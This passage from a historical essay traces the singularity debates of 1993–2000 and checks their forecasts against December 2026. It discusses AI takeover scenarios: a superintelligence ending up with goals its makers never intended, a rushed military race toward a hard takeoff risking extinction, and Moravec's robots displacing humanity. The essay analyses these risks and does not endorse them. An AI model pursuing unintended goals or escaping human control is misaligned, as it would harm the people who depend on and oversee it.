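Vinge replied by clarifying what he meant. If technical progress continued for some years, it was plausible that superhuman intelligence would be created, and this would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He had borrowed the word "singularity" from general relativity, which uses it for a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated one is needed. He did not mean that anything would become infinite. McCluskey argued that the mathematical word encouraged silly interpretations and proposed calling the event "the transcendence" instead. Vinge liked the suggestion but noted its religious associations.

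Of the items on Bostrom's list, Vinge's statement keeps superintelligence, weakens unpredictability and drops verticality, which he now described as "just a plausible side effect". This made his idea much easier to accept. It also removed the most disputed question, how fast things would happen, from the definition.

Brin distrusted the singularity's appeal. He placed the idea in a tradition he called techno-transcendentalism, along with Marxism, eugenics and the nuclear enthusiasm of the 1950s. He said he believed in a coming singularity anyway, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He thought weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save civilisation. This is a reason to hope for a singularity, but not evidence that one will come. Vinge admitted to a similar bias. He suspected that he had taken up the subject in the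 hope that logic and technology would satisfy some inner need.

### How fast progress would go

Hanson reduced Vinge's argument for rapid progress to the claim that "smarter entities reproduce even smarter entities faster". He wrote that people who find this convincing often imagine an engineer redesigning itself to be 1% smarter. If each further 1% gain is equally hard, each takes less time than the last, and the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's series of doublings.

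Hanson expected the task to get harder, because designers make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and each further year adds less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by less and less. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Better computers had made engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because chips had become harder to design. The engineers' case is the closest to Vinge's, because their tools improved along with their results, whereas students and factory workers keep the same brains.

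His other argument came from the economics of growth. A smarter or faster mind makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but does not by itself raise the rate of growth. Suppose the world economy produces 100 units a year and grows by 3% annually. If a new kind of mind lifts output to 120 and growth continues at 3%, output after ten years is 161 units instead of 134. The world stays a fifth richer than it would have been, but that gain equals only about six years of ordinary growth, and even a tenfold jump in output would equal only 78 years.

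An explosion requires the jumps to repeat. If output rose by an extra fifth every year, it would grow by almost 24% a year instead of 3%, and if the jumps also came closer together, growth would keep accelerating. Good argued that the jumps would repeat because each machine would design a better one. Hanson's point about one-time gains therefore refutes Good only if the easy improvements also run out.

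Hanson thought explosive growth was possible. In June 1998, his *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) had described a world economy with two modes, which differ in what limits investment. In the familiar slow mode, human impatience limits it, since people save only as long as the return makes waiting worthwhile. In the fast mode, returns are so high that only the world's total wealth limits investment. Historical trends suggested to him that the shift to the fast mode might come in about 150 years. He wrote that a new technology could bring it sooner, but only if it greatly raised the rate of return.

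More was certain that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that anything much smarter would follow quickly. He pointed out that humans already have that level of intelligence, and their cognitive scientists had not discovered how to raise it. Even if a superintelligence appeared suddenly, he expected its effects to be gradual, because it would have to wait for experimental results, find money and work with slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

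More admitted that the pace would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people, but he mainly considered one or a few. Software is easy to copy, however, as Hanson had emphasised in his article on uploads, so a world with one superintelligence might soon have as many as its computers could run. More's point about experiments is harder to answer, because adding minds would not shorten a test that takes a year.

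Benford also thought the physical world would hold back a singularity. He wrote that any singularity becomes non-singular if one adds a "resistive term" to the equation, and that in practice there is always some resistance. In his view, the few who moved beyond view would still depend on everyone else for necessities, but Vinge thought they would soon have their own infrastructure.

Vinge mostly relied on his 1993 analogy to argue that the transition would be fast: machines would outpace human thought as human thought had outpaced natural selection. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) took this to mean that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that the rate of progress had hardly changed over the last century while computers became enormously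 faster. Hanson thought most people would accept that their descendants might become unimaginable in a billion years, but that Vinge had given no analysis to support his radical claim that this would take only a few years.

Hal Finney answered the same day that Vinge probably did not have so simple a relationship in mind. He suggested that simulations might contribute little to research until they passed some threshold. All the world's computers together were still weak compared with all its brains, but at their current growth rate they would make up most of the world's thinking power within a few decades. Given problem-solving methods as good as people's, they could then multiply humanity's ability to solve problems by thousands, then millions. Finney worried that laboratories would produce ideas faster than society could absorb them, and he called the result "social shear" because some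 people would push ahead while others hung back.

Hanson was not sure that the growth in Finney's model was fast enough for Vinge's singularity. He estimated that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at the same rate, the economy would double about every two years. He also noted that people had always had more ideas than they could put into practice. Both points are fair, but doubling every two years is still fast. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, while one growing at Hanson's rate would become about a thousand times larger in 20. Finney's model would therefore transform the world well within a working life, though not in a month.

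Chislenko doubted that more computing power would be enough. He argued that if people could already model the intelligence of a small insect, and computers became a million times faster over forty years, the result would be "a lot of very fast insects". He also observed that forecasters tend to watch whatever is about to peak. They had plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and had now turned to computers. Vinge agreed about this habit but thought computing deserved special attention because of its plausible connection with superhuman intelligence.

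Vinge also described how the forecast might fail. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law," the best that software can do might increase only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of computer speed would then improve software by the same amount, so exponential progress in chips would give only steady progress in programs. Large software projects would keep failing because of their complexity. He suggested watching how engineers built their biggest systems. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if they kept to deterministic methods, but thought the singularity was probably on its way if they turned to unpredictable, biological ones. Today's trained neural networks are closer to the unpredictable kind.

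### Goldfish, insects and the laws of physics

Vinge had compared humans trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson objected that minds do not fall on a single scale on which each level is incomprehensible to those below. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem to have no abstract thought at all, whereas humans have general language, which lets them express a vast range of ideas and explain new ones to one another. Even if the best account of posthuman minds needed concepts that nobody had yet invented, he saw little reason to think that people could not learn them. Groups of people, he noted, already manage systems too complex for any one member. Hanson thought the future became gradually harder to foresee, like "a fog of possibilities", rather than being hidden behind Vinge's opaque wall.

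He also wrote that the word "unknowable" had stopped a great many intelligent people from thinking beyond a certain point, and that some of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

Finney replied differently to comparisons of this kind. Insects understand nothing, he wrote, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world that works, at its own level, on people. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have done well around people without understanding human society. By the same reasoning, people might predict a few simple things about posthumans without following their thoughts. The comparison offers limited comfort, because cockroaches acquired their instincts over many generations in which the ones with worse instincts died, and humans might not get many attempts at predicting posthumans.

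Nielsen began with the word "unknowable", which he took to mean unpredictable. He pointed out that a prediction can be useful without being certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified giving him a high probability of winning. A forecast about a world run by machines could be much less reliable and still be useful.

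He added that people can often discover what a technology will never do before they know what the technology is. Special relativity implies that a signal faster than light could carry messages into the past, which makes such signals very unlikely. In 1982 two groups of physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists had proved that no ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, so a superintelligence probably could not do so either. Nielsen conceded that these were arguably not the most interesting constraints, and that he was unsure how much anyone could say about politics or society. His examples refute the claim that people can know nothing about the future, but a superintelligence could still do an immense range of things within these limits.

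The focus of the criticism surprised Vinge. Other audiences had usually doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, but these commentators mostly accepted that and objected to his claim that a superhuman future would be unknowable. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he settled for the milder one that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from earlier progress and less knowable. Over the previous five or ten years, he had also come to find a tamer picture more plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with a vast unconscious organisation beneath it supplying extraordinarily good intuition.

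Vinge said that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans himself, though he did not quite rebuke his fans. If the change came slowly enough for people to influence it, he added, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". Hanson replied on 7 September that he was mostly satisfied, though he could not see why Vinge still liked the word. The symposium's clearest result was that Vinge, who had made the unknowability claim famous, now offered no more than an intuition in defence of its strong form.

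A narrower version of the dispute continued on the list, where Mike Lorrey argued that the singularity was really a horizon. As people became more intelligent they would see further, so the incomprehensible part would always lie ahead of them. On 19 September Vinge agreed that it might look this way to someone becoming superhuman, but he doubted that such a person would remain the same person. He wrote that a child develops from an embryo of four cells, but it would be odd to call the child an enhanced embryo.

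### Values and the race to be first

Bostrom rejected the idea that the world after the singularity was unpredictable, partly for a practical reason. If nobody could know anything about that world, people would have no reason to try to make it turn out well. He thought several predictions were already reasonable, such as that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several independent agents competed, economics would explain some of their behaviour.

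Most importantly, Bostrom expected that people would be able to influence what a superintelligence wanted, because they would create it or become it. The superintelligence would then have the power to make the world fit its wishes. Bostrom denied that a sufficiently intelligent being would revolt and choose some worthier purpose. He argued that this tendency was at most a law of human psychology, and that a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to see why anyone would want to make one.

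From this he derived what he called the track hypothesis. A few values are likely to be popular among the influential people of the time. Each value corresponds to a state of the world that contains as much of it as possible, and once events are on the track towards one of these states, they will continue until they reach it. Predicting the long-term future would require knowing which values the makers hold. Even then the details might be obscure, since it is hard to work out, for example, what arrangement of matter would produce the most pleasure.

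Bostrom's argument claims both that a superintelligence will keep its basic values and that those values will be the ones its makers intended. The first claim is stronger, and Yudkowsky later accepted it after arguing the opposite in the same symposium. For the second, Bostrom assumed that only "a serious mistake" would give the machine unintended values, a possibility he mentioned but did not explore. But if makers cannot reliably specify or check what they have put into a machine, as Witham and McCluskey had feared in 1993, such a mistake may be the normal outcome, and a machine could end up with a goal like the park benches without anyone choosing it.

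The risk of a mistake also depends on how rushed the makers are. Sandberg had asked whether one small group could use a new technology to dominate everyone else. He thought it unlikely, because rivals would be doing similar research and building their own prototypes. The United States had nuclear weapons first but could not stop others from developing them. To dominate, a group would need an unstoppable technology, a lead long enough to keep competitors from catching up, the means to detect them and the will to act.

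In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge imagined two states running military programmes to build a superhuman mind, each convinced that whoever finishes first wins for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race comes down to "final hours where very big chances are taken". He feared a hard takeoff, a transition to superintelligence within hours to months, in the middle of such a race. He thought most disasters would barely delay technical progress, but this one might cause extinction. The scenario does not require either side to dominate, so it could happen even if Sandberg was right to doubt dominance, and closely matched rivals may even take bigger chances.

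Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, which would take decades and be "ever so much safer". He gave Moravec's scenario of a protected Earth as an example. He still feared a hard takeoff in a 2008 interview, *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, where he described one that took about a hundred hours. He found this very scary but less implausible than most of his friends did.

### How the debate ended

Hanson had wanted Vinge to flesh out and defend his claims. On 11 September he wrote that, failing this, he would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky thought that Vinge was right but too abstract to debate. Without a specific AI design to examine, he argued, people could only set one analogy against another, with no way to resolve the disagreement.

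On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message in which Vinge listed the outcomes from most to least probable, while calling it "really foolish" to bet:

1. A very hard takeoff, arising from fine-grained distributed systems, which are networks of many small computers.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond ordinary software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's picture of humans and machines merging into a global superorganism, which Vinge expected to be very gentle.

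He rated the fast outcome, which he hoped to avoid, as the most probable, and the possibility that nothing would happen as the second most probable. He did not explain this order. He repeated his two-part definition and said it left the form of the posthuman world entirely open.

Half an hour later Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge's idea was specific enough to keep a discussion focused, but Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson said that Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing and speed were not part of the concept, and that Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on them or defend them. His criticism was fair on speed, where Vinge had mostly repeated his analogy, but Hanson overlooked how far Vinge had changed his position on unknowability in response to Hanson's questions.

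The next day Hanson observed that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend explosive growth, and the two then argued about the accelerating doublings. When Yudkowsky answered that many experts agreed with him, Hanson asked why he could find no coherent analysis that had been through editorial review. On 11 September, during the debate, Hanson had drafted a paper that modelled economic history as a series of growth modes, from hunting to farming to industry, each much faster than the last. When he revised it, he told the list in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000) that he was now basically predicting a singularity in the next century. He based this prediction on earlier jumps in growth, without relying on Vinge's argument about smarter minds.

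*Extropy Online* published the comments in 2000, and More and Vita-More reprinted a selection in 2013. Their chapter credits eight of the thirteen commentators, leaving out Benford, McCluskey, Porter, Sullivan and Yudkowsky. By then the philosopher David Chalmers had brought the subject into academic philosophy with a 2010 article, which drew 26 responses. In his reply to them, *The Singularity*, he treated "singularity" as another name for an intelligence explosion and left unknowability out of the definition.

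## The books by Moravec and Kurzweil, 1998 and 1999

Damien Broderick, one of the commentators at Hanson's symposium, wrote an early popular book on the subject. *The Spike* came out in Australia in 1997 and was named after the graph of progress, which he thought would soon look like a vertical line. In *Review of "The Spike"*, Yudkowsky (1997) told the Extropians list that it was "a fine book. Wrong, of course", explaining that the most anyone writing about the future could hope for was to be wrong but interesting. In *THE SPIKE reviewed*, Broderick (1997) reported many radio interviews but surprisingly few reviews, two of them "venomous and patronising". An American edition did not appear until 2001.

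By then, American readers had met similar ideas in two books by established engineers. Moravec's *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* appeared late in 1998. Ray Kurzweil, who had invented a machine that reads print aloud to blind people, published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* soon afterwards, in 1999. Both men argued that because the price of computing was falling, machines would match human intelligence within about fifty years.

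### Moravec's measure of the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec set out the calculation behind his forecast. He began with the retina, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

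1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The step from retina to brain is the weak point in Moravec's estimate. By his own counts, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would make the estimate a hundred times smaller. He also conceded that 100 million MIPS was probably too little to simulate every neuron, and would be enough only for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together.

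Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. The result fits his estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec thought this plausible but had no separate measurement of it, so the match could have supported a wide range of estimates.

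Moravec assumed that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when real people were cheaper. He therefore expected humanlike machines only once a powerful enough computer cost about $1,000, which he thought would happen before 2030. AI programs in 1998 typically ran on about 500 MIPS, and that power had to double 17.6 times to reach the level he considered necessary. This would take until about 2016 if power doubled every year, as it was then doing, and until 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months, so his date allowed for a slowdown.

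Moravec also blamed a shortage of computing power for how little fifty years of AI research had produced. Computers became much cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but research budgets shrank or had to cover more groups, so a typical AI program still ran on about 1 MIPS, roughly the power of an insect. When the available power began to double every year, programs could soon read text, recognise speech and drive cross-country. Moravec pictured this progress as a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. It had covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover the peaks (movement, hand-eye coordination and social life) within another half century.

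### Four generations of robots

In the book, Moravec expected "universal" robots, able to run programs for many kinds of physical work, to repeat the evolution of the brain in four steps:

| Generation | Date | Power in MIPS | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | 3,000 | Lizard | Moving and handling objects by fixed programs |
| Second | 2020 | 100,000 | Mouse | Learning from success and failure |
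| Third | 2030 | 3 million | Monkey | Rehearsing actions in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2040 | 100 million | Human | Abstract reasoning |

Moravec planned for sales to pay for each step. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4*, he sketched the first product, a small vacuum cleaner that maps rooms with cameras and finds its own power socket. In *Robots: Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he moved the first universal robots to 2020 and the mammal-like generation to 2030, ten years later than he had predicted in 1998.

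Moravec's later chapters cover what would happen to people. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that robots could "displace us from existence" rather quickly, and that this alarmed him less than it did many others because he saw the machines as humanity's children. Before that, people could have a comfortable retirement on Earth, protected and supported by "tame" superintelligences. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) described the economy Moravec had in mind, in which fully automated corporations that people own only in name compete for customers, mine asteroids and build factories in space.

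Moravec had shown the Extropians a draft of this arrangement in 1993, and Hanson had objected that whatever defeated the robots' laws in space would defeat them on Earth too. The book does not resolve this problem. Moravec wrote that the tame machines would support people "for a while", given careful planning and "diligent maintenance". The people responsible for this maintenance would be retired and much less capable than the machines.

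### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil asked why computing power grows exponentially and whether it would continue to after Moore's law ended. He expected Moore's law to end by 2020, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms thick. He pointed out that the trend was older than the chip. The price of a calculation had fallen throughout the moves from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and finally integrated circuits. He expected a sixth technology, perhaps chips built in three dimensions, to take over "without missing a beat".

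Kurzweil derived this from what he called the law of accelerating returns, which states that as order increases exponentially, the time between important events grows shorter. He defined order as information that fits a purpose, such as survival. He argued that an evolutionary process builds on the order it has already achieved and takes new options from the disorder around it, so its order grows exponentially and its products arrive faster and faster. He held that technology continues biological evolution and obeys the same law. He answered the objection that exponential trends usually end, as when rabbits fill a new habitat, by arguing that this process could not exhaust either of the resources it needs, its own order and the disorder around it.

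Kurzweil's conclusion does not follow from his premises. A process that builds on itself grows exponentially only if its gains stay in proportion to what it has already achieved. Hanson's objection to Vinge, that the easy improvements run out, applies here too. Kurzweil's chart of 49 machines is good evidence that computing grew exponentially until 1998. His evidence for the general law is much weaker, because he chose which events in the history of life counted as important.

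For the brain, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

He called this figure conservatively high. In 1997, $2,000 bought specialised chips that did about 2 billion such calculations a second, and 23 yearly doublings would bring them level with the brain by 2020. An ordinary $1,000 computer would take until 2025, but he preferred the earlier date because he expected most computing to be of the neural kind by then. His forecasts followed from these dates:

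- **2009:** A $1,000 computer does a trillion calculations a second. People dictate most of their text, telephones translate conversations, and cars steer themselves on some long-distance roads.
- **2019:** A $1,000 computer equals one brain. Most people see computer images through glasses or contact lenses, household robots are common and reliable, and life expectancy exceeds 100. People are beginning to have relationships with automated personalities.
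- **2029:** A $1,000 computer equals a thousand brains. Implants improve memory and reasoning, computers have read all available literature, and most people accept machines' claims to be conscious.

### What the dates depend on

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's, but that is only about 7.6 doublings, which take 11.5 years at eighteen months each. Moravec's forecast date also hardly changed when he revised his own estimate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalled an earlier estimate of 10 trillion operations a second, which he had expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030. By 1998 his estimate was ten times higher and his target price ten times lower, but computers had been improving faster, which offset both changes.

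The dates depend much more on how soon intelligence follows once the hardware is cheap enough than on the estimates of the brain. Kurzweil wrote that software was "equally important", and hoped to get it by scanning a brain and copying its circuits, or by training neural networks on human writing. He allowed nine years for this, from 2020 to 2029. Moravec allowed at least a decade, from the 2020s to 2040. Neither man derived his interval from anything, and if the software took fifty years longer, both forecasts would be wrong even if the estimates of the brain were corrected.

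Both arguments differ somewhat from Vinge's. Moravec did not use the word "singularity" in the 1998 paper or in his synopsis of the book, and in the passage where Kurzweil states his law, the word means the point from which the universe began. In Vinge's account, progress changes character when minds greater than human take over. Kurzweil's curve has no such break, because the same acceleration that produced the relay and the chip eventually produces the thinking machine. He still expected a computer that reached the human level to "necessarily roar past it", because machines work faster and can copy what they learn to one another.

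Kurzweil also rejected the claim that the future after the singularity is unknowable, in practice, by describing life in 2099. His guide is Molly, an invented woman who has by then merged with her software assistant. She tells him that unenhanced people can understand almost everything, although they could not follow the symphony she is composing. Moravec's view was closer to Vinge's. He wrote that extrapolation and reason were "totally inadequate" for predicting what machines free of human control would do, but he then devoted two chapters to such predictions.

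### Reviewers, Searle and Joy

Robert Killheffer's *Books* (1999) reviewed the two works together for *Fantasy & Science Fiction*. He had long championed AI and was ready to bet that $1,000 computers would match the brain's speed and memory within twenty years. But he doubted that scientists would decode the brain as fast as engineers improved chips, and he thought Kurzweil had nearly ignored who could afford to live as software. He found Moravec more convincing on the technology, because Moravec had spent his career on robots that had to work and described useful products at each stage, but Moravec's calm about extinction disturbed him. His main question for both authors was "Why would we want to?"

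Whether most people would want the technology is a good question to ask about uploading, which each person can decline. It matters less for machines that give a company or an army an advantage, because Vinge's argument from competition does not depend on most people wanting them.

The philosopher John Searle attacked the basic premise of Kurzweil's book in "I Married a Computer", published in the *New York Review of Books* on 8 April 1999. He argued that more computing power does not bring a machine any closer to understanding. His best-known example is the Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by looking up symbols in a rule book. For the review, he imagined a similar room in which a man produces good chess moves without knowing that the symbols stand for a game. Searle thought Deep Blue understood chess no better than this man did.

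Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the man is only one part of the system, like a neuron, and nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese. He added that the machines he forecast would copy the brain's organisation, unlike Deep Blue. Moravec had already answered the philosopher Colin McGinn, who had used the same example in a *New York Times* review. In *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"* (1999), Moravec calculated that a person following the rules by hand might need 50,000 years for each second of intelligent conversation. This shows why intuition about the room is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the room understands Chinese.

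Most of the forecasts could come true even if Searle is right that a computer running a program understands nothing. Such a machine could still do research, win wars and design its successor, which is all that Good's intelligence explosion requires. Searle's argument matters far more for uploading, because if he is right, replacing a living brain with a program would kill the person and leave a machine that only behaves like them.

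Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite lesson from the same forecasts. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000), he wrote that he had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction until he talked to Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and read part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book. Joy accepted that computers might be a million times more powerful by 2030. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves. Building a nuclear weapon had taken rare materials and a large state programme, whereas small groups might misuse these technologies with little more than knowledge. He proposed relinquishment, an agreement not to pursue some kinds of knowledge.

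John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied the same year in "A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists". They thought Joy had considered the technology but not the society around it. Genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable a few years earlier, until public resistance checked them. This is a fair answer to the claim that technology develops by its own logic, but a weaker one to Joy's main fear. Consumers can refuse a seed that a large company sells openly, but not a weapon that a small group makes in secret.

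### The forecasts in December 2026

Kurzweil first graded his forecasts himself, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Of 147 forecasts for 2009, he scored 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. His grading was generous: he had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and he counted phones in shirt pockets as examples. He had also predicted that supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing speed by 2009, but the fastest one that November, Jaguar at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, sustained less than a tenth of that speed.

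The hardware forecasts are the easiest to check. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card for home computers, the RTX 5090, at $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1999 money. It does about 105 trillion standard 32-bit calculations a second, so Moravec's 100 trillion arrived on time, allowing for the cost of the rest of the computer. Kurzweil's figure is about 190 times what the card does, and the card came out five years after his preferred date. With the crude 4-bit numbers that neural networks can use, Nvidia advertises about 3,400 trillion operations a second, which narrows the gap to a factor of about six. Kurzweil did much worse on memory. He expected $1,000 to buy a million billion bits by 2023, but at mid-2025 prices of around $3 a gigabyte that much would have cost about $375,000.

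Progress has also slowed. Nvidia's RTX 3090 of 2020 did about 36 trillion 32-bit calculations a second for $1,499. Between the two cards, calculations per dollar took nearly four years to double, while Kurzweil had expected doubling to take one year. At the slower pace, the 200-fold gap between his estimate and Moravec's amounts to 29 years instead of 11.5, so the size of the brain estimate matters more than it seemed to in 1999.

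The price of a home computer turned out to be a poor guide to when AI would arrive. Companies train the leading models in data centres that cost billions of dollars, though Moravec thought nobody would spend that much to imitate a human. Yet he had foreseen why they would when he wrote that big computers at the factory might process the training data and that the makers would then copy the results into every robot. A company that can sell the same trained mind to millions of customers can spend far more than $1,000 on training it.

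Machines have gained abilities in roughly the order Moravec described in his flood metaphor, but not at the pace he expected. Theorem proving is now well within their abilities. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, and AI has since progressed to research mathematics. Physical skills have developed more slowly, and no household has the universal robot that Moravec originally expected for 2010.

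Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 about conversation with computers came true a few years late, and millions of people now use chatbots as companions and teachers. The reliable household robots and lives of more than a hundred years that he also forecast for 2019 are still far off.

The main dated forecasts of the period, with Good's earlier one, now stand as follows:

| Forecast | Date | December 2026 |
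|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky: the end of the runaway doublings | About 2025, later 2021 | Wrong |
| Moravec: 10^14 instructions a second for $1,000 | Before 2030 | Roughly met in 2025 |
| Moravec: human-level robots | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10^16 calculations a second for $1,000 | About 2020 | Wrong |
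| Kurzweil: human-level machines | 2029 | Open |

Kurzweil's date of 2029 and the end of Vinge's window are close enough to judge against current systems. Today's models do best on well-specified tasks, the kind on which METR measured Anthropic's progress. They are less dependable in open-ended research, where they often settle for a first attempt and have trouble telling which findings matter. These weaknesses would have to disappear within about three years for Kurzweil's prediction to hold, and within about four for Vinge's.

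Vinge wrote as though a mind would pass the human level in every kind of thinking at once, so it is unclear whether his definition covers systems that are far above people in one kind of thinking and below a competent employee in another. He also expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers responsible, who would think they were "just tweaking some parameters". If he was right, the present weaknesses of AI are only slight evidence that his date will pass without the event.
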